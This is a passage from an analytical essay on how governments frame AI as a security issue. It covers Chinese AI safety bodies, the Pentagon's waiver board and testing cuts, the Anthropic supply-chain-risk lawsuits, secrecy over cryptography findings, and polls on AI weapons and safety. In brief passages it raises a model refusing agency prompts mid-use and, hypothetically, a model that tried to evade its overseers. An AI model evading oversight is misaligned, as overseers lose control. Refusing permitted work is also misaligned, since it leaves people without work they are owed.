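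*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed case study. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to examine the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that the association's experts, who include the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. They judge that the government probably supports the association mostly because it wants to take part in international discussions. Unlike its counterparts, the association showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself, though some of its members do.

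The sincere and diplomatic readings can both be true, because the experts can believe what they say while their sponsors value being included in international discussions. Singer and colleagues add that ideas that enter a government for one reason can later influence it for another.

The 2025 World AI Conference was proposed as an early test of whether top leaders would take advanced AI risks seriously and make concrete commitments. By that standard, the results of the 2026 conference were mixed. Xi attended and spoke about human control, but the commitments he announced were 5,000 training places for developing countries, several regional cooperation centres, and weather-warning systems for thirty countries. A new World AI Cooperation Organization has opened in Shanghai. These may all do some good, but none of them limits what a Chinese laboratory can build.

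Texts for a domestic audience are the most likely to be sincere, because they are harder to explain as diplomacy. The Third Plenum's decision gave instructions to the Party's own officials, and few foreigners would have noticed if the clause on AI had been missing. But domestic texts are vague about which harms they are meant to prevent, and *anquan* is most likely to mean political security in them. Officials speak most plainly about human control in speeches for foreigners.

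The delays the Chinese government is willing to accept are a better guide to what it believes than its official statements. According to Abiri, China's pre-release review of chatbots held up Baidu's for about six months, at a time when Chinese companies were badly behind. The Party is clearly sincere about controlling political content. If it delayed a leading model for as long because the model could help someone make a pathogen or had tried to evade its overseers, that would be much stronger evidence that it takes those risks seriously than another speech warning about AI.

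## Secrecy, waivers and coercion in practice

By the end of 2026, the Pentagon had a board that could waive its internal rules, and its independent testing office had about half its former staff. It was also fighting Anthropic in court after labelling the company a risk to national security. China had told some of its AI researchers to stay away from the United States. Officials justified some of these measures by invoking war, but other measures had more ordinary reasons, and it is often unclear whether the measures made anyone less safe.

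### The waiver board

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has had the power to waive the Pentagon's own rules since January 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the "blockers" Hegseth wanted removed include authorizations to operate. Software needs these security approvals before it can run on a military network.

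The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, and even the board's critics haven't named a test that it skipped. In an interview with WashingtonExec (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman objected that Hegseth's memo doesn't mention compensating controls, such as closer monitoring of a system that had a shorter test.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) approve of removing many of the barriers, which they say were "long overdue for removal". They credit 18 months of work, but the board was then seven months old, so it can't have done all of it. They object that when the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight on May 1, it didn't increase evaluation staff, equipment or lawyers to match. If they are right, risk could rise without anyone waiving anything,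 because the same testers would have more models to check.

New models have also arrived more slowly than Hegseth's language suggests. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. They arrived on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An official described this as "wartime speed". The delay suggests that some of the old approvals still took time. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed its 30-day target, because that target applies to future purchases and adding a supplier takes longer than updating a model from an existing one. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department did miss its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

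Thirty days is long enough for some tests but far too short for others. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without one (0.9999^30,000 is about 5%), or 1,000 trials a day for 30 days. A computer can easily send a model 1,000 written questions a day, but nobody can run 1,000 realistic exercises a day with a human crew.

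The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which speeds up security approval for software, went live on October 23, and the Army plans to use frontier AI models in the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Faster approval could also be safer if the models find more flaws than human testers do, but not if they miss the same problems the software fails to handle.

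The Pentagon has also added rules, including procedures for AI-assisted software that took effect on September 8 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Congress put nearly two dozen AI provisions into the defence law for fiscal 2026. Many of them speed up adoption, but others require standards, and one creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). The same law required a review, due on August 31, of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems (Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*). The board could in principle waive the September procedures, because they are the Pentagon's own, but it could not waive what Congress requires. Legislators can therefore protect a particular test from being waived by writing it into law.

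### The testing office

The Pentagon's independent testing office lost much of its staff before the board existed. Congress created the office, called the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after complaints that the armed forces were buying weapons that didn't work as advertised. It oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, so a programme manager can't easily hide a bad result.

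In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He also replaced its director and allowed seven days for the changes, MIT Technology Review reported that June. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that the cut would weaken oversight.

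Hegseth left the testing rules in place, but the office now has half as many people to carry out the same legal duties, which probably means less scrutiny of each system. Much of the lost work may have been redundant, but one would want to see the review before believing that half of the office's work was.

The cut is poor evidence about AI in particular, because it came seven months before the AI strategy and applies to ships and missiles as much as to software. Hegseth's stated reason for it was efficiency, so it barely counts as securitization under Floyd's test, which requires officials to justify a measure by citing the threat.

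A second memo from January 2026 matters more for AI. It put Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of six innovation organisations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. They include the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the Pentagon's test facilities. Michael's office also runs the waiver board. The official responsible for getting AI into use quickly therefore has a large say in how the Pentagon tests it, and the office that could question his decisions has shrunk.

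### How Anthropic became a security risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of coercion, because both sides had to present their evidence to a judge. Most of the facts below come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms always barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, attacks without human control). With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

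That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

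Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought these threats contradicted each other. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and that governments worry most about such suppliers.

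Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth then ordered that Anthropic be designated and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with it. The Pentagon itself would have six months to switch.

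This was a securitizing move against an American company under a law written for another purpose. Congress passed the provision in 2010 to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" military information systems, and the Pentagon had attributed that risk in its own instructions to foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements.

Hegseth also skipped several of the steps that normally come first:

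- Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result.
- The law requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Nothing in the file shows which alternatives anyone considered.
- Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the ban.
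- The order to contractors had no legal basis at all, as the government's lawyers later conceded.

Michael had argued that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found no evidence for this. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then dropped that argument and said it feared the company might secretly tamper with a future version. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

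### Two laws and two answers

Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied the company due process. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and that case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation and referred to the military's needs "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In a September filing, the Pentagon told the court that Lin's ruling was irrelevant because the two designations were separate actions under separate laws (quoted in MLex, *US government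 says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

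The judges differed mainly over how much to trust an official who invokes national security. Lin looked for an urgent danger and found none. She also thought the government had failed to show that suspending the measures for five months had done any harm. This second point is weaker than it seems, because the other designation stayed in force throughout and the Pentagon was already moving away from Claude.

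Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, including former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The government had one supporting brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In his comment on Lin's decision, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", because commanders then can't be sure what it will do. The government also told Lin at the July hearing that hidden guardrails in a model could endanger soldiers and civilians, Lawfare reported.

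This is a real safety argument. Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and a refusal in the middle of a battle could get people killed. That is a reason to buy a different model, but it doesn't explain why an unrelated company that sells boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude.

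Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both the appeals ruling and Lin's ruling on the other law stand.

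### What the dispute did to safety

Losing the two limits may have changed less than either side implied. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use, so the limits relied on the Pentagon keeping its word. Even then, they reduced risk only if the Pentagon would otherwise have crossed them. It isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon has since used any model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous attacks. Trump's June memorandum forbids unlawful domestic surveillance and orders a revision of the rules on autonomous weapons, but as Nguyen and Horowitz point out, it leaves open who decides what is lawful.

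The switch to other models was a bigger change. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command had used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved all of the Maven work, and about 90% of its classified work in total, to other companies' models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

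Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster". Neither remark shows how often the new models pick a wrong target. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, so if AI played a part in all of them, one extra error per thousand would mean 13 more wrong strikes. The replacements could just as well make fewer errors than Claude did. Michael also had a good point about dependence. Relying on a single company was a mistake whatever one thinks of the dispute, because with several suppliers the military can drop a model that turns out to be unsafe.

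The most serious harm to safety may come from the effect on other companies. A company that thinks its model is unsafe for some task now has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet, because Trump's memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit government use. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that the punishment would discourage debate among those who best understand the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse". In the earlier model, officials who hear fewer warnings underestimate P, the added chance of catastrophe. A company can still warn the Pentagon without writing a limit into its contract, but officials can ignore a warning more easily than a contractual limit.

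### Secrets, ordinary and otherwise

Secrecy is harder to study than lawsuits because a well-kept secret leaves no record. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI had a classified annex, but presidents have attached such annexes to security directives for decades, so this one is weak evidence of an emergency. The Pentagon regards some of its own secrecy as a problem. In October 2026 it began a trial of AI for managing classified information, and the memo announcing the trial described outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents as "endangering" the department's mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

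Governments also invoke national security to keep ordinary software secret. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes how Spain refused in 2018 to release the code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Officials cited national security because the exemption was convenient, although the country's security did not depend on the program. In 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code.

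The cryptography findings of December 2026 are a more serious case. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to those standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

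Most of this secrecy is normal practice. Someone who finds a security flaw usually tells whoever can fix it and withholds the details from the public for a while. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally allows 90 days for a fix. In 2017, researchers who had found a weakness in encryption chips made by Infineon told the company and waited about eight months before announcing it.

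The American government heard about the weaknesses first, which is unusual. A faulty chip has a manufacturer to tell, but a flaw in widely used mathematics has no single owner, and the government sets many of the standards. It also employs the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes and could use the weaknesses before other people have switched to something safer. There is a precedent from the 1970s, when IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers that academics didn't publish until around 1990. They kept it secret, but they also made sure that the American encryption standard could withstand it.

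For now, withholding the methods probably makes people safer, because attackers could use them at once while operators need months or years to replace their systems. But it also means that operators outside the governments concerned don't know which systems to replace first. The methods may not stay secret for long, since two companies found weaknesses separately and a third could do the same. Withholding them would start to look like emergency secrecy if it continued long after operators had had a fair chance to switch.

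### China's limits on travel and information

In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The following month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a published rule, so it is hard to tell how many people the limits affect.

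In spring 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign institutions from parts of its collection, including theses and conference papers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was reacting to American think tanks' use of open Chinese sources to study subjects such as the Chinese military's purchases of AI. Since September 2021, China has required technology companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and has barred researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Anthropic and OpenAI also told their government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told the public, but they did so voluntarily.

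Chinese officials already had wide powers over travel and data, so it is difficult to say which rule Beijing set aside. "Exceptional" poorly describes measures that the ordinary law allows, and few people in China could object in public.

China's secrecy most likely affects risk indirectly. Foreigners who can't read Chinese theses or meet Chinese engineers have to guess how far China has got, and American officials who already fear a surprise may overestimate it. An overestimate would raise R or Q in the model and make haste look more attractive. But the secrecy is far from complete. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, DeepSeek described its training methods in *Nature* in September 2025, and Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai that July for a round of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

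### When alarm led to oversight, or to very little

Alarm about AI itself has produced some oversight. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. A few days later Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

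An intelligence chief is in charge, which is typical of a security issue, but the measures are closer to the risk-based politics that Corry described because they waive no rules and compel nobody. Anthropic is now among the companies that have a safety agreement with the government, which also calls it a supply chain risk.

The accord could reduce risk if the auditors see internal tests that outsiders have never seen. Several of the companies already had safety teams, so the auditors are the larger change. But minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. And because the accord is voluntary, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can leave.

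The Genesis Mission was described in grand language but had modest results. It was compared with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, yet McKenzie (2025) points out in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that Trump's order committed no funding to it. A researcher who inferred exceptional measures from the comparison would have been badly wrong.

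### The missing measurements

Each measure could plausibly have moved risk in either direction, and the table lists the kind of record that would help to settle it.

| Measure | How it could raise risk | How it could lower risk | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver board | Skipped tests miss faults | Testers spend less time on paperwork | A list of waivers, with faults found later |
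| Smaller testing office | Fewer independent checks | Money goes to better tests elsewhere | Faults found after fielding, before and after the cut |
| Action against Anthropic | Companies stop warning about their models | The military depends less on one supplier | Error rates of the old and new models on the same tasks |
| Cryptography secrecy | Operators fix the wrong systems first | Attackers lack the method | The share of vital systems that switch before the method leaks |
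| Chinese travel limits | Rivals overestimate each other | Dangerous know-how spreads more slowly | Foreign estimates of Chinese AI, checked against later evidence |
| White House Accord | A weak audit gives false comfort | Auditors catch dangerous models | Releases that a company delayed or changed after an audit |

The Pentagon could produce some of these figures quite easily. It tested Claude before using it and presumably tested the replacements, so it may already be able to compare their error rates. Kane and Chaudhry had only a public benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from 2025, covers older models and does not test target selection.

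The measures most clearly linked to emergency framing tend to have the least visible results. Hegseth created the waiver board as part of a "wartime approach", but there is no public example of a dangerous waiver. The cut to the testing office more clearly reduced scrutiny, but he justified it mainly as a way to save money and time. In the Anthropic case, the public can read the president's accusation, the Pentagon's emails and two courts' reasoning, but can't find out whether the model that now helps choose targets makes more mistakes than the one it replaced.

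## Surveys, experiments and simulation games

Memos and court records show what officials did, but not whether talk of a threat changed anyone's mind. An experiment can test that by giving two groups the same choice, described differently to each, and comparing their answers. Researchers have run such experiments about refugees, climate change and autonomous weapons, nearly always with members of the public. Polls and simulation games add some evidence about how people weigh the dangers of AI against the danger of falling behind.

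### Security framing outside AI

In the widest comparison, *The power of a promise*, Antoine (2022) analysed how 22,443 people in 29 countries answered two questions about surveillance from an international survey. The first asked whether the government should have the right to monitor e-mails and other information exchanged online. The second mentioned measures "in the name of national security", then asked whether the government should have the right to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge. A third of respondents accepted surveillance more readily in the second question, 20% accepted it less readily, and 47% gave the same answer to both.

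The effect depended heavily on the country. Swedes and Norwegians were far more favourable when the question mentioned national security, while people in Hungary, India and Turkey were less favourable. Antoine suggests that people in democracies associate the phrase with foreign attackers, while people under more authoritarian governments associate it with a hunt for enemies at home. Neither left-right politics nor having voted for the government made a significant difference.

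This was not an experiment. Everyone answered both questions in the same order, and the questions differ in more than the mention of security. Reading people's e-mails may sound more intrusive than "collecting information", which could explain some of the change. Antoine argues that the difference in wording would, if anything, hide part of the effect, because people hold stronger opinions on specific questions. But if those opinions are mostly hostile, the vaguer question would get more support even without the appeal to security.

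In *Public Support for State Surveillance*, Ziller and Helbling (2021) ran experiments in four European countries. They found that people were ready to approve far-reaching surveillance, including facial recognition, but that support depended on the policy's design and the context. The details of a measure therefore matter, as well as the reason a government gives for it.

*Securitization through the schoolbook?* (Ide, Detges and Leimeister, 2019) reports an experiment on the effect of alarmist text about climate change on 359 German students aged 14 to 19. All of them read the same textbook passage about the causes of climate change. Each student then read one of two further texts, assigned at random. One encouraged students to help by turning off lights, and the other predicted mass migration and violent conflict, with the war in Darfur as its first example. Students who read the alarmist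 text were 16% more likely to call action "very urgent", with a margin of error from 5% to 26%, but they were no more likely to call climate change an important or immediate problem.

Alarm had much less effect on what the students would accept. Ide and colleagues found only weak signs that it directly affected support for stricter laws, for changes in the students' own lives, or for German interference in countries that fail to protect the climate. They did find a possible indirect effect, in which alarm made the problem seem more urgent and so raised support for laws and lifestyle changes, but not for interference abroad.

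The study had no group that read only the first passage, so some of the gap may have arisen because the text about turning off lights made climate change seem minor. Only five of the 44 schools contacted took part, and they may have cared about the environment more than most.

Schnyder (2021) found in *How Does a Security Frame Affect Support for Refugee Protection* that a security warning had no overall effect on support for protecting refugees. The experiment recruited people online in France and Germany in the summer of 2019. Some read a paragraph warning that governments may be unable to tell refugees from terrorists, and the others read nothing. Schnyder thinks the warning may have lost its effect because people in both countries had lived alongside refugees for several years.

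The sample of 85 people, 39 of whom read the warning, is too small to support that explanation. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. According to McGillen's *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (2021), messages meant to frighten people typically have an effect of about 0.29 standard deviations. Schnyder's experiment would miss an effect of that size roughly three times in four.

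McGillen's doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde reports four experiments. In the largest, with 833 usable responses, all participants read that corruption in other countries threatened American security. McGillen chose the topic because few people would already have firm views on it. Some participants then read that the American government could do something about the problem, and others read that such efforts rarely succeed.

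Two groups read an article with the same description of a threat, but one version had a hopeful ending and the other a discouraging one. Fear peaked at about the same level in both groups, 2.4 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale. It then fell to 1.6 among people who read the hopeful ending but only to 1.9 among those who read the discouraging one. The second group also rated the threat as less serious and was more likely to feel manipulated by the article. McGillen concludes that a securitizing move works best when it frightens people and then relieves the fear.

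A simpler explanation for part of this is that the hopeful ending gave readers a reason to think a policy would work, and people may sensibly support policies they expect to work, whether or not they feel relieved. Belief that the government could help predicted support for a response, while peak fear predicted only how serious the threat seemed.

The other three experiments tested whether thoughts of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. An article about deadly heat did not bring more death-related words to mind, nor did it make 300 Americans more dogmatic. In the last experiment, 200 American climate sceptics wrote about either their own death or being shamed in public, then read an article presenting climate change as a security threat. Those who had written about death saw a greater threat, contrary to the prediction, but were not significantly more willing to support measures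 against it. McGillen notes that the participants were living through a pandemic and may already have been thinking about death.

### When framing works

Security framing seems to change how urgent or serious people think a danger is more readily than it changes what they will accept in response. The German students and the American sceptics both fit this pattern. The surveillance study is the main exception, but its design is the least able to separate the effect of the frame from other factors.

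Security framing probably works best when people associate "security" with outside enemies and when they hear about a response that sounds workable. It is less clear whether people with settled opinions resist it. Antoine found that those who most disliked surveillance changed their answers the most, but this may partly reflect the four-option scale, since anyone who had already picked the lowest option could only move up.

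If McGillen is right about workable responses, people who warn about China have an advantage over people who warn about AI itself. An official who fears a rival can propose building AI faster, which any rich government can start immediately, while one who fears losing control of AI has to propose something like a verified agreement with that rival. Such an agreement sounds much less achievable, so listeners may decide the danger was exaggerated. This is a lot to infer from one online experiment about corruption, but it would help explain why audiences accept national securitization more readily than macrosecuritization.

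### AI weapons and a rival that builds them first

In 2025 Gallup ran a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% were in favour. When asked to consider other nations developing the weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%.

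The 14-point swing is large, but it is not clearly a framing effect. A framing experiment changes the description while keeping the facts the same, but here the facts changed too, because a rival now had the weapons. Someone could consistently oppose starting an arms race and support catching up in one, without changing how much danger they would tolerate. The question also didn't mention accidents, so nobody who answered it was agreeing to a particular risk. Although the Axios headline names China, the question was about other nations in general.

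People's answers also depend on the options available. The think tank ITIF (2026) gave Americans a middle option on AI-controlled weapons. 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, 49% wanted to research but not deploy them, and 13% opposed even research. Yet 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, even if it chose never to deploy them. Some of Gallup's 53% may also have wanted the country to have such weapons without using them.

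Support for a treaty is higher still. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Program for Public Consultation gave people a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before asking their opinion. 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards an international treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. This is compatible with the Gallup result, since a person can want every country to give up a weapon and still oppose their own country giving it up alone.

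An older experiment tested the language of an arms race directly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* comes from a 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 Americans the year before. All of the participants in the experiment read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- one said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior National Security Council official;
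- one warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk; and
- one gave the same warning but appealed to the good of all people, and quoted Stephen Hawking.

Only the article with Musk made much difference. It produced a 27% drop in agreement that the country should invest more in military AI. The nationalist article barely changed opinion, perhaps because all participants, including those who read no article, had just heard about an arms race. The appeal to humanity also had little effect, although it contained the same warning of war as the Musk article, so it is hard to say whether the Musk article's effect came from the warning, the speaker or chance. Musk's name would probably affect Americans differently today.

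The participants mostly saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Their agreement with one policy was almost unrelated to their agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), and on average they weakly favoured both.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a newer survey experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target. The type of opponent had no significant effect, while information about the risk changed opinions in similar ways in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

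This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that facts about safety can compete with talk of enemies. But both opponents in the experiment were hostile, so it shows only that they had about the same effect, not how people would have answered if the story had no enemy.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found a slight tendency for people who fear AI to want more of it in the armed forces rather than less. For the study, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement.

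Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support. Hawkish views on the use of force were associated with 0.17 points more support, and belief in AI's risks with 0.10 points more. The risks included unemployment, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives, and threats to humanity's existence.

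Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the reverse, and they offer two explanations. People may think their own country needs a technology this dangerous, especially if other countries are developing it. Or people who rate the risks highly may think AI is important in both good and bad ways. The first explanation would support the idea that fear of AI can contribute to a race to develop it. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations because it questioned each person only once and included no experiment.

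Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost any statement in a survey, which would raise their scores for risks, benefits and support alike. Two other results seem to fit this explanation. People with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI, again contrary to prediction, and people with moral objections to lethal autonomous weapons were more supportive of its non-lethal uses. Until further research rules this explanation out, the link between fear of AI and support for military AI deserves little weight.

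The firmest finding is that the system that kills without human involvement was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Average support for it still fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain.

### Safety rules and the lead over China

When pollsters ask about AI in general, Americans usually choose safety over speed. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that could mean losing the American lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though their support was weaker than Democrats'. Swartz gives no exact percentages, so the majority could be narrow.

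Gallup found a much clearer preference about safety rules in the same 2025 research as the result on weapons. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held that view and also wanted to keep the rules.

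Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the preference with a better method. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI and had them pick one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies took charge, and whether regulation was national or international. The researchers could then work out from people's choices how much each feature mattered, without asking about it directly.

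Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features, and it was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Americans, Britons and Germans had the strongest preference for safety. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

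The proposals didn't name a rival or mention any downside to safety, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their minds if a safer policy meant losing to China. The 12-point gap is also modest, and people often chose a proposal that put innovation first.

Other polls have asked only how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND takes this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. Support appears weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which found in June 2026 that 43% of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called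 it not too important or not important at all.

The two results are closer than they look, because another 34% of Pew's respondents chose "somewhat important". Adding them gives 77%, near RAND's 72%. Many of the people RAND counted as seeing AI leadership as important may hold that view only mildly. Pew also found large differences by party and age. Leading in AI mattered a great deal to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30.

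### Why the polls seem to disagree

A campaigner could quote these polls as evidence that Americans want to win the AI race whatever the risk, or that they would gladly give it up for safety. The results differ mostly because the polls asked different questions.

| What pollsters asked Americans | Cost or condition in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How important is leading in AI, out of 10? | None | 72% said 6 or more |
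| How important is it for the United States to lead in AI? | None | 43% said extremely or very |
| Keep the safety rules or develop AI as fast as possible? | Slower development or fewer rules | 80% would keep the rules |
| Should rules on AI be stricter? | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority said yes |
| Should the country develop autonomous AI weapons? | None | 39% in favour, 48% opposed |
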